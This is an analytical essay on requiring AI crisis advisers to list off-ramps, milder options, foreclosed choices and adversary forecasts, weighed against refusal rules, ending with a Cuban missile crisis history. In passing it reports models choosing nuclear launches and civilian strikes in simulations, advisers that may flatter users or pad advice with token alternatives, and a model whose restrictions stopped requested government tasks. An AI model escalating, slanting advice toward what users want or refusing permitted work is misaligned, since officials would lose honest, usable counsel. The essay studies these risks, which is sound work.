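# Requiring off-ramps and de-escalatory options alongside every AI crisis recommendation

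## What the requirement asks of an AI adviser

An AI crisis adviser analyses an international crisis and proposes actions to human officials, who decide what to do. Newer advisers run on a large language model ("model" for short), the kind of AI that reads and writes text. The main fear about such advisers is escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. A system that keeps proposing the more forceful step may help cause a war that neither side wanted, even if a person approves every step.

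One proposed safeguard would require an AI adviser to accompany every recommended action with a way out for the adversary, a less escalatory option for its own government, a list of the choices the action closes off, and a forecast of what the adversary will do. This is a process requirement, meaning it applies whatever the system recommends. Under the more familiar safeguard, content-based refusal, the system declines some requests because of what they ask for.

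### From reading reports to ranking plans

Armed forces usually call these tools decision support systems. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the tasks that officials and vendors have proposed for them into three groups. The first is awareness of the situation, such as mapping forces, spotting odd ship movements or summarising news coverage. The second is planning, where the important task is generating "courses of action", the military term for candidate plans. The third is prediction, such as warning that a country is preparing for war or estimating the chance that a chosen plan will succeed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares US Military Academy cadets with the general public, lists generating courses of action among the tasks that military systems can already help with.

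An AI crisis adviser reads the reports, works out what is going on, drafts several courses of action, estimates how each would turn out and then ranks them. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, illustrates this with a battlefield example. Software agents combine intercepted enemy messages, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts from people nearby to produce a ranked list of targets, with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only the forces already on station. The system returns a plan with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of the harm, which the officers weigh against the chance that the target escapes.

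People make every decision in this story. But the analyst asked for strike options and received only those, and by the time the commander joined, the remaining question was which risk to run. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". The requirement is meant to address that earlier stage.

### Current use

The United States is the best-documented user. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. In May the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI vendors it allows on its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

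A newer project, Agent Network, comes closer to advice in the ordinary sense. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds". The commanders make every decision. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the project, says it extends "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

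Everyday access has also widened. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that two more commercial models joined the department's internal portal at the end of August. Oliverio (2026) reported in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* that the military version of ChatGPT there can be used with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive material below the level of secret.

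Other governments want similar tools, though less is public about what they have. Probasco and colleagues collected official statements from several of them. Japan aimed to speed up decisions with AI by 2027, and China's army had invited proposals for software to model the decisions of battalion and company commanders. In one statement, Russia looked forward to AI "completely eliminating the influence of the human factor" in political and military decisions, which is directly opposed to the spirit of the requirement.

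Nearly all of this concerns targets and plans in a war that is already under way or that planners are preparing for. Much less is public about models advising ministers or heads of government in a standoff short of war, where off-ramps matter most. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Some of the nuclear interest is in early warning. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes work on AI that would combine satellite and radar data to separate real launches from false alarms, and cautions that judging whether a launch is a genuine threat requires political context that the software may lack.

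### What the nuclear pledges cover

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will remain in control of nuclear use, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). They are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two nuclear-armed states are Israel and North Korea.

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* shows that states' commitments to human control vary a good deal in wording. India's foreign secretary told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that nuclear decisions "will remain under human control". Russia says human judgment plays "a decisive role". China and the United States jointly affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in 2024. The United States, Britain and France went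 further in a 2022 joint paper, promising human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions.

The word "informing" extends the promise of human involvement from the order to the advice behind it, but that promise does not settle what the advice must contain. The states have not agreed on definitions or on any limits on the use of AI tools in nuclear operations, and SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found limited clarity even about what "human control" means.

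A government can keep the literal terms of its pledge while a model drafts the list from which its leader chooses. As Jensen and colleagues write, models "may still shape the assessments and options that reach decision-makers". In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball worries that commanders under pressure will receive "algorithm-generated menus of response options" that leave out creative solutions. The benchmark that Jensen and colleagues built shows how easily this can happen. Its crisis questions offer five choices: four threats or uses of force, and "no escalation". The researchers acknowledge that the choices omit private signalling and conditional negotiation. A short fixed list suits their purpose of comparing models, but a leader using it in a real crisis would have to come up with the idea of a private message without help.

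### The four duties

Suppose a government believes a rival's freighter is carrying missiles to a disputed island. The ship will arrive tomorrow. An official asks the AI crisis adviser what to do, and it replies only, "Board the ship." That advice may be sound, but it gives the official very little information. The table shows what each duty would add. The scenario and its percentages are invented.

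| Duty | Line added to "Board the ship" |
|---|---|
| An off-ramp for the adversary | "Tell them privately tonight that the ship may turn for home and that we will not publicise it." |
| A de-escalatory option for one's own side | "Or follow the ship at a distance and ask a neutral state to inspect the cargo in port." |
| The options foreclosed | "Once our sailors are on deck, letting the ship pass will look like a retreat." |
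| The expected adversary response | "Protest, and an armed escort for the next ship: 60%. The crew submits and nothing follows: 25%. Shots at the boarding party: 15%." |

An off-ramp is, roughly, a way for a party to a crisis to stop or back down without losing more than it can bear. The adviser has to find one for the other side, which means considering what the rival's leaders could accept as well as what would hurt them. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) mentions that crisis bargaining often requires leaders, among other things, to put themselves in their opponents' shoes.

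A de-escalatory option is an action one's own side can take to lower the intensity or risk of the conflict. An off-ramp also leads away from a fight, but the rival has to take it. The freighter, for example, turns for home only if the rival orders it to. The government can call off the boarding and follow the ship without anyone's agreement, although the inspection in port would need some. An adviser that offered only off-ramps would leave its own government waiting for the rival to act.

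The options foreclosed are choices that will become unavailable, or much more damaging, once the government acts. Letting the ship through would do the government little harm today, when the rival may not know that anyone has noticed the cargo. The government could still let the ship go after boarding it, but that would do more harm.

The expected adversary response is a forecast, with probabilities, of what the other side will do after the action. This is probably the hardest of the four to do well. Probasco and colleagues advise commanders to give extra scrutiny to any system that predicts human behaviour, because more data cannot remove all the uncertainty about an opponent's next move. A recommendation to board a ship already depends on some belief about how the rival will react, and the requirement at least makes that belief explicit. An official who sees a 15% probability of "shots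 at the boarding party" can ask where the number came from.

Even with the added lines, the adviser still recommends that the government board the ship, and the official may well agree and give the order within a minute. The requirement also lets the adviser rank the de-escalatory option last, as long as the adviser includes it.

### Listing an exit and offering it

The adviser writes for its own government, and the rival does not see its recommendations. When the adviser lists an exit for the rival, it only tells some officials about that option. The rival learns of it only if those officials decide to offer it.

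In the freighter case, suppose the official strikes out the line about a private message, perhaps because a leak would look weak at home, and the boarding goes ahead. The adviser has still met the requirement in full. But the freighter's captain, who sees a helicopter overhead, knows nothing about permission to turn round, and neither do the captain's superiors. They face the same crisis as if the adviser had recommended the boarding without an off-ramp.

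A government can offer a way out through actions as well as messages. For example, its navy can leave a rival ship's route home clear and hold back its boarding party for two hours, which is an offer if the other side notices. Like a message, this requires a decision by the government, and the rival still has to believe that the exit is real.

An inspector can check whether an adviser lists exits by reading its output. Whether adversaries end up with more exits depends on what officials do after reading that output, so this claim needs other evidence. A listed exit also cannot signal weakness to an adversary who never hears of it. The objection that offers of compromise invite pressure therefore applies only to making the offer, which the government remains free not to do.

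The government can carry out much of a de-escalatory option on its own, so requiring an AI adviser to offer one can change the course of a crisis even if no message reaches the other side.

### The nearest existing rules

The requirement is a proposal that no government or armed force appears to have adopted for its AI systems. It is less certain whether any AI laboratory has written something similar into its policies.

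The most obvious place for an American rule would be the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI across the US military and intelligence agencies. It calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and orders standard methods for testing it, though Kane and Chaudhry complain that it names no office responsible for the assurance it requires. It does not require alternatives, off-ramps or forecasts of an adversary's reaction. A classified annex was due within 90 days and could contain such a rule.

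The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. On a plain reading, a vendor that wanted to build the four duties into a model already in service on its own initiative would first have to tell the government and get its approval.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that select or engage targets with some independence. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it does not cover systems that present commanders with ranked courses of action. To close that gap, they recommend a named person accountable for each engagement, careful human review of every target, readable records of the system's reasoning, and legal reviews. Their recommendations do not include an exit for the adversary. The memorandum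 ordered an update of the directive by early September 2026, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published one.

The closest match is a pair of requirements for human planners, introduced in the 2017 edition of *Joint Planning*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's planning manual. Regional and functional commands must provide "multiple feasible options" to their superiors, and planners must identify operational and strategic risk for decision-makers. Like the proposal, these requirements govern what must accompany a plan without restricting which plan is chosen, but they are looser about content. Three ways of stopping the freighter by force would satisfy the options requirement on its own, and a statement of strategic risk might not include odds on what the rival does next.

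The Heritage Foundation, which does not oppose nuclear weapons, supports something like the fourth duty. Its *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical commander who gives a model several options, all of them strikes, and asks which would most likely end a conflict and which carries the highest chance of a full nuclear response. The answer would be one input among others, and humans would still make the decision.

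## Requiring alternatives compared with refusing to advise

Under content-based refusal, someone defines a class of subjects or actions, and the system declines any request inside that class and answers the rest. A process requirement instead sets conditions on the reply. The adviser must carry out the four duties whatever action it recommends. Changing only the recommended action shows the difference. Under a refusal rule, that change can turn an answer into a refusal, while under a process requirement the adviser still has the same four duties.

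### One blockade plan under both rules

Suppose the government in the freighter example decides that stopping one ship is not enough, and an official asks the adviser for a plan to blockade the island. A blockade is traditionally an act of war, so a cautious developer might well put it on the refusal list. The official then gets a short refusal, and perhaps an offer to summarise the history of blockades.

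Under the process requirement, the official gets the plan: where the warships should wait, which cargoes they should stop, and what a captain should do if a vessel will not halt. The official also gets four additions, all invented for this example. Ships that turn back before the line may leave without being searched or publicized. The navy could instead track and photograph every ship without stopping any. Once the government announces the blockade, it can no longer settle the matter in private, and every ship it lets through will look like a concession. The rival will probably turn its ships around and protest (55%), but it may send an escort to test the line (30%) or retaliate somewhere else (15%).

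Refusing to plan a blockade is clearly safer only if the official would do nothing without the system's help. If the air force has already proposed a bombing plan, a blockade may be the mildest serious option left, as it was for the advisers to President Kennedy who preferred one to an air strike on Cuba in 1962. A system that refused to plan it would withhold help from the more cautious officials.

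### The argument for process

The argument for preferring the process requirement has four premises:

1. Experts disagree about which actions are reckless.
2. The same action can be prudent or reckless depending on the exit that goes with it.
3. A refusal leaves the official with no advice, or with another tool.
4. Disclosing the alternatives leaves the decision with humans who are accountable for it.

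Expert disagreement is plausible but hard to measure. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) ran a wargame, a simulated conflict in which the players choose the moves, with 214 national security experts and a fictional US–China crisis. But it was designed to compare the experts with models, not to find out which moves they thought reckless. Experts surely disagree more about some moves than others. They could argue at length about a blockade, but few would defend a nuclear attack on a state that is already losing and cannot fire back.

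Expert disagreement can also be a reason for caution. When engineers disagree about whether a bridge will hold, the city closes it. But a crisis continues while the adviser says nothing, and the official still has to choose. So disagreement is a good reason to avoid a long refusal list, but only a weak reason to avoid a short one.

An invented example shows how much an exit can matter. Suppose there is a 25% chance of shooting if the rival's ships press on into the blockade. If the rival's leader can turn the ships round quietly, the chance that they press on is 20%, so the overall risk of shooting is 20% × 25% = 5%. If the leader can retreat only in public, the chance that they press on rises to 80%, and the overall risk to 80% × 25% = 20%. An official who will accept a risk of at most 10% should approve the first blockade and reject the second, although both use the same warships in the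 same waters. A refusal list would stop both plans or allow both, depending on whether it includes blockades.

A developer could write a more specific rule, under which the system declines to plan a blockade unless the plan includes an exit, but that is nearly a process requirement. The numbers also hold only if the government offers the exit and the rival believes the offer, which no rule about the adviser's output can guarantee.

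A refusal doesn't necessarily leave the official without advice, because it might send the question back to government staff who know the rival well. A more serious problem is that the official may turn to another tool, especially now that the Pentagon has several AI vendors to choose from. Touchent found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models decline a direct question about nuclear use but answer it in another setting.

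Touchent asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state whose opponent could not retaliate. Five of them chose to launch in most runs, whatever the language of the prompt and even when their side was already winning. In that winning position, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. The prompt deliberately left out civilians and morality and told the models that their leaders expected to win, so these rates are a poor guide to the advice a real cabinet would get. But the models differed widely, so an official who leaves a cautious model may end up with a much less cautious one.

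An official can also escape a process requirement by switching to a tool that leaves out the required alternatives, but is less tempted to because the first tool has already supplied the plan.

### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

A government may also come to see a supplier that refuses as a danger. Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, and the company would not relax them. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026, which bars the armed forces and their contractors from using Claude.

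On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That worry had some basis, since Stanciuc reports that, according to the opinion, Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The two sides had also argued over whether the contract ruled out using Claude in a military operation then under way overseas. The majority held that balancing the competing risks was up to the president and the secretary of war.

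Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not let the government blacklist a supplier for enforcing its restrictions openly and honestly, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, had struck down a parallel designation under another law, finding no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model". Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

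The dispute concerned weapons and surveillance, not Claude's advice on handling a standoff, but it bears on the choice between the two safeguards. A government can replace a supplier that refuses with one that has fewer restrictions. An adviser required to include alternatives still produces the plan, so the fear of a sudden shutdown does not apply. But a government could also object to the added alternatives, particularly if a vendor imposed them without asking. The requirement would be more secure if the government wrote it into its own rules or contracts.

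Anthropic may still have been right to refuse, because a company that gave up every restriction its customer disliked would keep the contract without providing any safeguard.

### Whether disclosure keeps humans accountable

The last premise, that disclosure leaves the decision with accountable humans, has had something close to a real test. During the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship that they believed was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. They were relying on an "entirely false" report by an intelligence analyst who had used AI, and military planes were in the air before anyone caught the error. CNN uncovered the episode, which one of its sources thought "almost started a war", and Keating recounts it in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026).

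Humans were in charge throughout, and the four duties would not have corrected the false report, because they cover how to respond to the facts rather than how to check them. An off-ramp for the ship's owners and a forecast of China's reaction would both have been based on the reported cargo. A de-escalatory option, such as following the ship, might have allowed time to discover the mistake, but only if a commander had chosen it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to report the uncertainty in their sources, and that AI makes it easier to be confident.

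The evidence on how far people defer to such systems is mixed. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for an AI targeting system called Lavender, despite signs that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. But *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a study whose participants were wary of military AI advice, especially when many civilians might be harmed, and weighed recommendations more thoughtfully when they came with an explanation. That is encouraging for the process requirement, although explaining one option is different from listing others.

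Accountability also requires naming in advance who must answer for a decision, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend for targeting. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) distinguishes accountability from traceability, the ability to reconstruct from logs how a system reached its output. A perfect log of the blockade advice would show that the adviser listed a milder option at 9:14, but not who must answer for ignoring it.

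*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which deals with AI in civilian government, proposes that auditors look for officials who approve recommendations faster than anyone could read them, and track how often each official overrides the system. An official who never overrides it is probably not exercising judgment. International crises are too rare to produce useful override rates, so auditors would have to collect most of the data in exercises.

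On this evidence, disclosure alone does not keep humans accountable, but an official who received a milder option in writing cannot later claim that nobody mentioned one.

### Acts that no alternative can excuse

Some acts are wrong even when they come with alternatives. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains in its discussion of defence that the law of war requires every attack to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. An attack aimed at civilians is unlawful even if the planner also listed a gentler option.

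If the official wants the blockade to stop all food until the islanders starve, the adviser could still satisfy all four duties. It could even supply a clear off-ramp by proposing that food be let in again on the day the island surrenders. But that exit is a ransom demand, and it makes the plan more effective as an atrocity. The usual argument for process, that a good exit can make a dangerous action prudent, fails here.

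Models can't be relied on to avoid such plans by themselves. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), models making decisions in a simulated conflict chose strikes on civilian targets, at rates that varied by model.

Refusal also has value because someone who wants to commit an atrocity normally needs the help of many people, any of whom may refuse. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov chose not to alert his superiors when a computer wrongly reported an American missile launch. Petrov was rejecting an alarm rather than an order, but his case shows how much can depend on one person declining to pass something on. If an AI adviser replaces the staff officers who used to draft plans, and it drafts anything it is asked for, the process loses several people who might have refused.

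A refusal is crude, and a determined official can often get around it. But the official must then find another system or person, and each extra step gives someone a chance to object. For the worst acts, this argument for refusal seems decisive to me.

### Decision laundering

The process requirement could also make bad decisions look better. Suppose a president has privately settled on the blockade before the staff asks the AI adviser for a plan. The adviser includes an exit, a milder option and a set of probabilities. The president reads the first page and signs. A spokesperson then truthfully tells the press that the government had a full range of alternatives in front of it. This is decision laundering, which means putting a decision through an advisory process after it has been made so that it looks like the result of deliberation.

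Leaders sought advice about going to war long before computers existed. Probasco and colleagues retell Herodotus's story of Croesus, who consulted the oracles after deciding to go to war with Persia. An oracle replied that he would destroy a great empire. He took this as encouragement, but the empire he destroyed was his own.

AI may make laundering easier because a model can write plausible alternatives in seconds and may slant its advice toward what the user wants. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that decision support systems may do the latter, for instance by playing down estimates of civilian harm. Such a system could detect which way the president leans and supply token alternatives that satisfy the rule but that nobody is meant to choose. Required disclosures also tend to become routine, and readers then skip them.

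*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* uses "value laundering" for passing off a contestable value judgment as technical neutrality. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, make a similar objection to the phrase "human in the loop", which people use to suggest safety without examining what the human does. People could come to use "we considered the alternatives" as the same kind of cover.

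Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*, note that military organisations have begun using language models in open-ended wargames to explore the consequences of real decisions. They argue that this influence on decisions calls for more research into whether the systems are safe and whether people can understand their reasoning. A government worried about laundering could go further and demand an auditable safety case before it uses an AI crisis adviser.

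A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists its components as objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and stresses that it is more than a checklist. It could usefully complement the four duties, which an adviser could satisfy as a checklist. For a crisis adviser, the objective might be that officials actually weigh the alternatives. The evidence could come from exercises in which testers secretly improve the milder option and see whether more officials choose it. If nobody's choice ever changes, officials probably aren't weighing the alternatives. The scope would state which models, crises and languages the tests covered, and Touchent's results suggest that the languages matter.

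Safety cases can also give false assurance. *Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledges this criticism, noting that a good safety case is very hard to write or review. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that engineers first designed safety cases for predictable systems built to a specification, which AI models are not. An outside reviewer with access to the exercise records would help, but a government may be reluctant to let an outsider see its crisis planning.

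### Whether the requirement is neutral

A hawkish critic can fairly object that the process requirement builds in a preference about content. Supporters present it as neutral because it applies to every recommendation and forbids none, but the adviser must always add a milder option and never has to add a harsher one. Someone also has to judge which options count as milder. If the real danger in a crisis is that the government looks weak, the rule pushes every official a little in the wrong direction.

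One answer is that the adviser was never neutral. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' foreign-policy recommendations differed widely from one model to another and depended on which state was acting. Rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, could change the decision. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) quote Panda and Reddie's view that models' training text is skewed towards coercion, but they put more weight on the objectives that a game gives its players. On either account this bias can be adjusted, and simple changes to a model's instructions have greatly reduced escalation in simulated crises. Somebody is therefore already choosing the direction of the advice, even if only by keeping the default.

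This answer shows that neutrality is unavailable, but not that advice should tilt towards restraint. The best defence of that tilt is probably that one of the two possible mistakes is worse than the other. An official loses a minute by reading an unnecessary mild option, whereas missing a good one may lead to war. A government that starts with restraint can also usually become more forceful later, but it cannot undo having opened fire. There are exceptions, such as an invasion that only a quick response could stop.

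The rule could also require an escalatory option. The blockade plan would then come with a milder alternative, such as tracking the ships, and a harsher one, such as bombing the port. This symmetry would make the rule easier to defend to hawks. It would also let the official see what a firmer policy would involve when the adviser recommends something mild.

But requiring a harsher option would put a more violent idea in front of every official, including those who had not been considering one. People choosing from a list often favour the middle item, so adding a bombing option could make a blockade look like a moderate compromise. The rule becomes absurd near the top of the escalation ladder. If the recommendation is already a large conventional attack, the harsher option might be a nuclear strike or a crime. Military staffs are also likely to propose enough forceful options without the rule.

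Requiring both would therefore make the rule look more balanced but could make its effects worse. It seems better to let officials ask for a harsher option whenever they want one, and to admit that the requirement favours keeping a peaceful choice in view, because calling it neutral would be a small case of value laundering.

### Refusing a few acts and requiring alternatives for the rest

Each safeguard works best where the other is weak, so the two can be combined. The adviser would refuse to plan a narrow class of acts and include the four additions in all its other advice.

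An act belongs in the refusal class if no exit could make it acceptable, settled law already forbids it, and the adviser can recognise it from the plan. Deliberate attacks on civilians and the starvation of a population meet all three conditions. A strike on a military target that might cause excessive civilian harm often fails the third, because recognising such an act depends on disputed facts about who is nearby and how much the target matters. Such a plan should go to a human lawyer. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's battlefield example, a military lawyer helps weigh this kind of risk before the strike.

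Nuclear use is the hardest case. Many people would put it at the top of any refusal list, but states that rely on nuclear deterrence plan for it and would not accept an adviser that declined to discuss it. A workable compromise might be for the adviser to analyse nuclear risks and an adversary's nuclear threats but leave any recommendation to launch to humans.

The government and the supplier should agree in writing, before a crisis, on the class of requests the system will refuse, and test those refusals in exercises. This would reduce the risk of a surprise shutdown during an operation, although the Anthropic contract shows that written terms do not prevent disputes about what they cover. A short list of refusals is easier to test. The tests should vary the setting and language of a request, because a refusal that depends on particular wording offers little protection.

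When the adviser refuses, it should say so plainly and offer lawful help with the underlying problem. If an official asked it to help starve the island, it would decline and offer to plan a blockade that stops missile parts but lets food and medicine through. If the official accepted, the new plan would include a way for the freighter to turn back.

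## How the Cuban missile crisis left Khrushchev a way out

The blockade of Cuba in October 1962 is the best-known example of a blockade that left the opponent a way out. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had secretly shipped nuclear missiles to the island while his officials assured Washington that he would send only defensive weapons. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the sites on October 14, and President John F. Kennedy learned of them two days later. On October 28 Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Historians still argue about how much the way out that Kennedy gave him influenced that decision.

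### From an air strike to a blockade

At first, Kennedy and most of the advisers he called together wanted to bomb the missile sites. The group soon became known as ExComm (the Executive Committee of the National Security Council). In *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson*, Kornbluh (2022) quotes Kennedy as saying on a secret White House tape from the first day, "We're going to take out those missiles." That afternoon, Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the United Nations, urged him to explore a peaceful solution before ordering any strike. In a memo the next morning, Stevenson added that Kennedy should make clear that nuclear missile bases anywhere were negotiable.

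By October 20 Kennedy's advisers had split, and he read two rival plans at one meeting. According to the minutes (National Security Council, 1962), Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, argued for a blockade. He listed its disadvantages before its advantages, saying it would be slow, would cause political trouble at home, and might make the United States look weaker abroad. He also said that the missiles would leave Cuba only if Washington was "prepared to offer something in return", and named the American missiles in Turkey and Italy as the likely concession.

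General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted an air strike. He argued that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles before the Soviets hid them. McNamara replied that a strike would destroy two-thirds of them at best. The Joint Chiefs' plan called for 800 sorties, which he expected to kill several thousand Russians and probably lead to an invasion. He doubted that Moscow would accept that without a major response.

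Kennedy chose the blockade and told the military to have a strike ready within days. His officials called the blockade a "quarantine", the word Secretary of State Dean Rusk preferred. McNamara valued it partly because it kept other choices open, and an intelligence estimate predicted that Soviet ships would not try to force their way through. The blockade also gave Khrushchev an easy first step back, because he could order his ships to stop or turn round without announcing anything. After an air strike, he would have had to decide how to respond to the deaths of Soviet soldiers.

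Kennedy and Rusk also limited their demand to removing the missiles. One adviser wanted to stop oil shipments to Cuba as well. Rusk objected that this would blur the difference between removing the missiles and bringing down Fidel Castro's government, and Kennedy put the idea off. If the Americans had demanded Castro's removal, Khrushchev could not have accepted and still claimed to have protected his ally.

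The quarantine took effect on October 24. *In Time of Crisis* (Alsop and Bartlett, 1962), a magazine article by two journalists with good access to the White House, reports that Kennedy ordered the navy not to intercept a Soviet ship until it had to, because he wanted to give Khrushchev time to think. Soviet ships stopped or turned back, but Soviet crews went on building the missile sites, so the quarantine had not solved the original problem.

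### Khrushchev's two letters

On October 26 Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long private letter. He compared the two of them to men pulling on a rope with a knot in the middle, and hinted that he would remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The hint was so vague that McNamara called the letter "fluff" and pointed out that it never offered to remove them. A Soviet embassy official had put the same bargain more plainly to an American television reporter, who passed it on to Rusk.

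The next morning Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter. Khrushchev (1962), in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, now also wanted the United States to remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey, where it had placed them under a NATO decision. Kennedy thought the missiles were militarily useless and had tried to get them out the year before.

ExComm had to work out why the terms had changed overnight. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, guessed that hardliners in Moscow had overruled Khrushchev. But according to the archive's summary of *Presidium Protocol 62* (Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union, 1962), Khrushchev raised his demands himself and dictated the new letter. The advisers were therefore planning a way out for Khrushchev while misreading his position.

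### What Khrushchev needed to be able to say

The debate that followed survives on tape. Bundy later transcribed it, and Bundy and Blight (1987) published an edited version in *October 27, 1962*. Bundy was one of the people arguing, but the transcript does not especially flatter him.

Kennedy was the strongest supporter of a trade. He said that to any rational person "it will look like a very fair trade". If the United States refused it and then attacked Cuba, he expected the Soviets to seize Berlin or strike Turkey. He reminded the group "how quickly everybody's courage goes when the blood starts to flow", and he expected the allies who now opposed the trade to wish that he had taken it.

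Most of his advisers disagreed. Bundy warned that if Washington seemed to be trading away Turkey's defence for its own safety, every NATO ally would wonder whether it was next. Nobody in the room was eager to attack, but they disagreed about whether it would do more damage to publicly refuse an offer that looked reasonable or to alarm the allies by accepting it.

The most useful advice came from Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow. Kennedy thought Khrushchev could not remove the missiles without a concession in Turkey, now that he had publicly asked for one. Thompson disagreed, and told the president that the important thing for Khrushchev was to be able to say, "I saved Cuba, I stopped an invasion."

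Thompson was describing a face-saving exit, which lets a leader back down without public humiliation. He first worked out what Khrushchev would need to say afterwards, then what the United States could do to make it believable. Khrushchev had claimed that the missiles were there to defend Cuba. If the United States promised not to invade, he could say that the missiles had served their purpose. Kennedy also gave up little by making the promise. His brother Robert, the attorney general, remarked that the United States had always given such assurances and would gladly repeat them.

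Thompson was arguing against the Jupiter trade when he said this. He feared that a full exchange, missile for missile and plane for plane, would leave Soviet forces settled in Cuba. He understood better than the other advisers what Khrushchev needed in order to retreat, but he also wanted to frighten him more. "Let's push harder," he said later that day, and suggested stopping a Soviet ship or destroying an anti-aircraft site.

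Kennedy remained doubtful but agreed to try accepting the bargain in the first letter and leaving Turkey for later. People later called this the "Trollope ploy", after the novelist Anthony Trollope, whose heroines treat a squeeze of the hand as a marriage proposal. Robert Kennedy usually gets the credit, although History News Network notes that some participants and scholars credit others, including Thompson.

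Meanwhile the military pressure was growing. A Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. The Joint Chiefs recommended a large air strike by Monday, October 29, with an invasion to follow. McNamara then took the group through what he thought would happen:

1. An attack on Cuba would have to be all-out, and would almost certainly lead to an invasion.
2. The Soviet Union would probably respond by attacking the Jupiters in Turkey.
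3. NATO would have to answer, at the very least by hitting Soviet warships or naval bases in the Black Sea.

McNamara called that last step "damned dangerous" and proposed disarming the Jupiters before any attack so that the Soviets would have less reason to strike Turkey. Vice President Lyndon Johnson asked why the United States shouldn't trade the missiles if it was willing to give them up anyway. By trying to forecast the Soviet response, McNamara had led the group back to the trade it had been resisting.

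### The pledge, the promise and the warning

That evening Kennedy sent Khrushchev a public pledge, a secret promise and a private warning.

Kennedy made the no-invasion pledge in a letter that the White House also gave to the press, so Khrushchev could quote it to anyone. *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (Kennedy, 1962) first required work on the bases to stop and the weapons to be made unusable under United Nations arrangements. If Khrushchev then removed the weapons, the United States would end the quarantine and give assurances that it would not invade Cuba.

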